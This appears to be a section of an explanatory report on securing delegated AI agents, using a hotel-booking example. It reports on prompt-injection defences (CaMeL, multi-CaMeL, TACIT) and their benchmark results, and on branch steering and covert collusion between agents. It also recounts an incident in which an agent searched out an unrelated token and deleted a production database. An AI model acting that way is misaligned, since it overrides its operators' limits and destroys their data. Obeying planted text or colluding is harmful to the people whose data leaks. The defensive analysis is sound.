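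A hotel may not need hidden instructions to influence an agent's choice. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, showed AI shoppers pairs of matched products and added one sales sentence to one of them, such as a claim about how many customers had chosen it. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. Six kinds of sentence each led models to choose the product at least 95 per cent of the time at equal prices, but the price increase needed to cancel the effect ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 per cent. At the top of that range, a 291-euro room with a sales sentence would be as likely to be chosen as an identical 240-euro room without one. The tests covered headphones and coffee machines, so the hotel figure is an illustration. Some of the sentences would be useful information if true.

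A narrow permission does put a ceiling on the damage. If h(r) is the harm that a request r would do, the worst that a single request can do is:

Worst harm = the largest h(r) among all r in Allowed(chain)

Because of attenuation, each agent in the chain can lower this maximum but not raise it. A single booking can cost Ana's firm at most 400 euros, and with a running total, all the bookings together can cost at most 900.

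The agent still chooses among the permitted options, and an attacker who influences the choice can push it towards the worst one. Ana could narrow the options by listing five hotels that her firm already trusts. No other hotel could then get the booking, whatever its page contained. But only a grant that names the right hotel can guarantee that the agent picks it, and to write that grant Ana would have to choose the hotel herself.

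### Two harmless permissions

The ceiling applies to one request at a time, but some harm comes from a sequence. Suppose Ana also lets the booking agent read her calendar, so that it can fit the stay around her meetings, and send messages to hotels, so that it can ask about late arrival. Reading the calendar reveals nothing to outsiders, and a message about arrival times gives away little. An agent that does both can send a hotel the names of the clients Ana is about to meet. In symbols, the harm from the pair can exceed the sum of the separate harms:

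h(r₁, r₂) > h(r₁) + h(r₂)

The calendar service and the hotel platform each check their own chain, and both chains are valid. According to Bucci, this failure happens because nothing evaluates an agent's combined authority when the agent acts. A service that did so would need a list of every permission the agent holds at every company, which would make it close to the central service that signed chains avoid.

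Ana can instead give the two permissions to separate agents. One reads the calendar and passes on only the arrival time, and the other writes to the hotel.

If one agent must do both jobs, its operator can control where the data goes. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao et al., 2026), the agent writes a short program instead of calling tools directly. The paper's system, TACIT, wraps secret data in a container. The program can process the contents only with functions that have no access to files or the network, and the result stays wrapped. A program that put Ana's calendar entries into an outgoing message would fail the compiler's checks and never run.

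Odersky and colleagues ran 131 trials with each of two models, using a project that contained secret files. Neither model leaked anything with the wrapper. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept the secrets in 98.5 per cent of trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 91.6 per cent. The restriction did little harm to ordinary work. Agents did slightly better than usual on customer-service tasks, and one model's score on a coding test fell from 43.3 to 41.7 per cent.

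TACIT doesn't guarantee that an agent will make good choices. When its developers tested it on a standard set of prompt-injection attacks, the only attack that succeeded concerned a hotel recommendation. The compiler didn't reject it because a recommendation is a permitted output.

### CaMeL and its results

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, limits what untrusted text can make an agent do. It divides the work among three components:

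1. A privileged model reads only the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a program that sets out which tools to call and in what order.
2. A quarantined model reads untrusted text, such as hotel pages, and extracts the details that the program needs. It can't call any tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from. Before each tool call, it applies rules about which data may go where.

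In the Lisbon case, text on a hotel page couldn't add a payment or an email to the program. A rule could also keep Ana's calendar data from reaching a hotel, which would address the problem of combined permissions described above.

The usual test of defences against indirect prompt injection is *AgentDojo* (2024), which covers office work, messaging, banking and travel. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) compared several defences on it using GPT-4o. They could not fully reproduce CaMeL's results, so they used its published figures.

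| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0% |
| A model that filters tool results | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0% |

CaMeL also uses about 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to an undefended agent's. This overstates its performance when there is no attack, where the table shows a gap of 29 percentage points, although the two figures being compared come from separate runs.

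Bhagwatkar and colleagues take the filter's perfect score as a sign that the benchmark's attacks are too weak, so the filter may not be the better choice. It has to recognise each attack and may miss a cleverer one. CaMeL's protection against added steps doesn't depend on recognising attacks, because the model that writes the program never reads the hotel page.

The newest comparable results, from October 2026, show that this protection can fail when one agent instructs another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) planted an instruction in a database of job applicants, then asked a team of three CaMeL agents to send a colleague a summary of the applicants. The first two agents treated the database text as data, but the coordinating agent then put its summary into a message to the third. The third agent took the whole message as its user's instruction and also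 emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

The Lisbon agents could fail in the same way if the planner copied a hotel's description into its instructions to the booking agent. The planner's signature would be genuine, and the hotel's words would carry the planner's authority. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask, any such hierarchy of two or more agents that includes an untrusted tool has some task in which planted data can change the plan.

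The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into an instruction and data. The instruction can't contain anything that came from a tool, and the data travels separately, hidden from the model that writes the receiving agent's program. The test used 949 attacks per model on a version of AgentDojo that divides each set of tools among several agents.

| Model | Successful attacks without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
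|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

The two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, resisted nearly all of these attacks without help. They still aren't safe, because attackers who adapted their text to the model succeeded against every leading model in a large public competition. The tests also left out CaMeL's rules about data, so they show only that planted text failed to add steps.

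These defenses reduce task success less when the models are stronger. On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, but by 13.4 for the two strongest. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest. Most failures occurred because the model had to write its program before it had any results. For example, if a hotel turned out to require a phone call, the agent couldn't make one unless the program already allowed for it.

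A fixed program can still contain a bad option, and an attacker can trick the agent into taking it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering. Suppose the booking agent's program says to book the second hotel if the first is full. A false notice that the first is full then leads the agent to book the second, without adding a step to the program. The agent can guard against this by checking availability in the platform's own records, but those records don't show whether a hotel is quiet or convenient for the office. The paper also applies CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. This version kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of leading models, so the loss of performance is much greater where an agent has to react to what appears.

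### Agents that collude

Dividing permissions between two agents helps only if the agents stay within their separate jobs. If the calendar agent includes a client's name in a note about arrival times, and the messaging agent forwards the note, information from Ana's schedule reaches the hotel even though each agent stayed within its own permissions. This can happen without the agents planning it together, since one company may run both, or both may have read the same planted text.

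Agents can also pass information through choices that their grants allow. If eight rooms fit Ana's limits, the choice of room can carry three bits of information (log₂ 8 = 3) to anyone who watches the bookings. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in TACIT, where an agent could signal a secret by how long a calculation takes.

Detecting secret collusion could require combining evidence from several agents, according to research by Rose and others that Peters-Gill and colleagues cite. In a chain that crosses organisations, that evidence is spread across several companies' logs. The companies can compare logs after an incident, but someone would have to collect them all to monitor the chain continuously.

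Narrow permissions reduce what an agent can leak. A calendar agent that can read only 3 to 6 March can leak only those four days of entries. Ana's firm can also choose agents from different operators and give them different sources to read, as it can with approvers, so that one break-in or one poisoned page is less likely to affect both agents.

### Tools the principal never knew of

Ana can learn from the platform's records that the planner brought in the booking agent. She may never learn that the booking agent sent her name and dates to a price-comparison tool at a fourth company, because the platform has only the booking agent's signature and no record of the tool. Bucci calls such a tool a shadow delegate. It can't exceed the booking agent's authority, so the 400-euro limit still holds.

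A chain includes a hand-over only if somebody signs a grant for it. An agent can call a tool without signing one, especially if the tool requires no credentials. Prakash cites a 2025 Knostic scan that found no authentication on any of about 2,000 servers offering tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

Records inside companies may not help identify the agent responsible either. *AI Identity* reports that 45.6 per cent of organisations run agents on shared API keys, which are secret strings that give a program access to a service. If five agents use the same key, the service's log can't show which one made a call.

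The booking company is in the best position to prevent this. It can send all of the agent's outgoing traffic through a gateway that allows connections only to listed addresses and logs each one. TACIT includes a similar list for the programs it runs. Ana still has to trust the company to maintain the list, so her firm's contract should let the firm inspect both the list and the log. She can also withhold her passport number from the booking agent until a hotel needs it.

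### Permissions that outlive the task

If Ana's client cancels the meeting at 09:35, the booking agent can still buy a non-refundable room until 09:50. Bucci calls this ghost execution, where a credential still works after its purpose has gone. Renewing a credential shows that its holder is still running, but doesn't show that anyone still wants the task done.

Ana can solve part of this problem simply by limiting the grant to one successful booking, so that the permission ends when the agent completes the task. This limit doesn't cover a cancelled task, because the platform receives no information about the meeting unless somebody provides it.

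Many permissions last for months. In April 2026, the cloud company Vercel reported that someone had gained unauthorised access to some of its internal systems (Vercel, 2026). According to the security company Penligent's summary of a Context.ai statement, an intruder obtained access tokens belonging to users of Context.ai's software and used one to enter Vercel's Google Workspace. A Vercel employee had connected the software to a work account and chosen "allow all" when it asked for permissions. Context.ai says it is retiring the product. A permission tied to an active subscription, or one that expired after a month without use, would have given the intruder less time.

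### Judging authority again at the moment of action

Bucci argues that these failures all happen because systems check authority when they issue a permission, though the situation may change before the agent acts. Software engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. The hotel platform already avoids part of the problem by checking expiry, revocation and approvals at every request. Bucci would also check whether the task still has a purpose and whether the person responsible for it can still endorse it.

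The second question covers the case where Ana is too unwell to notice a problem or send a message, and so can't revoke a grant. Bucci therefore proposes five states, each with its own rule.

| State of the person | What the agents may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Follow current instructions | Ana is at her desk |
| Temporarily unavailable | Continue within what she has already allowed | Ana is on a flight |
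| Impaired | Do only what she approved in advance for this state, and hold new instructions | Ana is confused after an operation |
| Unresponsive | Act under a person she named in advance | Nobody has reached Ana for days |
| Permanently incapacitated | Follow her earlier wishes under a legal representative | Ana can no longer make decisions |

The rules apply to every person in the chain, so Ben's condition would matter as well. They seem excessive for a hotel room that Ana wants within two hours. They make more sense for an agent that pays an elderly person's bills for years, because a gradual loss of capacity is likely and others may notice it before the person does.

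One objection is that the platform would depend on reaching a server that reports Ana's state or a person who confirms it, and signed chains were supposed to remove that dependence. Whoever runs the server could also freeze all her agents. Bucci suggests working out a person's state from presence, responsiveness and patterns of behaviour, which would mean watching Ana closely. The proposal does not settle who would have the legal authority to make that judgement.

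Bucci argues that lost connections and absent people are normal, so silence should count as information instead of an error. This helps only in part, because agents can't tell from silence whether someone is on a long flight or has had an accident. If Ana's agents strictly followed Bucci's default of refusing when in doubt, they would stop whenever her phone lost its signal.

A short-lived signed confirmation is a workable compromise. Ana or a named deputy signs a statement that the trip is still on, and the agent presents it with the grants. The platform needs no extra connection, but the information may be as old as the confirmation's lifetime. Over an eight-hour day, somebody has to sign eight times if each confirmation lasts an hour, or 48 times if it lasts ten minutes. Signing that often can cause approval fatigue, and if a phone signs automatically, the signature shows that the phone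 is on but not that anyone has checked the trip.

A monthly confirmation from the principal or a deputy is worth the effort for permissions that last months. For short tasks, an early expiry time gives much the same protection with less trouble. A large or irreversible action justifies waiting for a person, even one who is sometimes out of reach.

### The deleted database at Railway

In April 2026 an AI agent deleted a company's production database. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database. The agent sent Railway a single command to delete the storage volume, with a valid bearer token.

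According to the customer, the agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it had a problem with a credential. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, searched for a token and found one in an unrelated file. The customer had created that token to add and remove web domains, without realising that it also allowed deletions. Abdelwahab explains that the token covered the whole account.

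The most useful change would have been to limit which actions the token allowed. If it had allowed only domain changes, Railway would have refused the deletion whatever the agent decided. The deletion happened even though nobody had attacked the agent and it was trying to help, so the customer couldn't rely on the agent's good intentions.

Other choices described earlier would have helped less reliably. Requiring proof of possession would have made the copy in the file useless unless the agent could also reach the key. Requiring a person to approve deletions would probably have stopped the command if that person had noticed which volume it named.

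Railway recovered the data. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, deletions through Railway's website were already delayed by 48 hours, but deletions by command were immediate. Railway now delays both by 48 hours and is reassessing how finely customers can limit a token. The delay also protects against an agent that needs permission to delete volumes but picks the wrong one, because the customer has two days to notice and undo the mistake.
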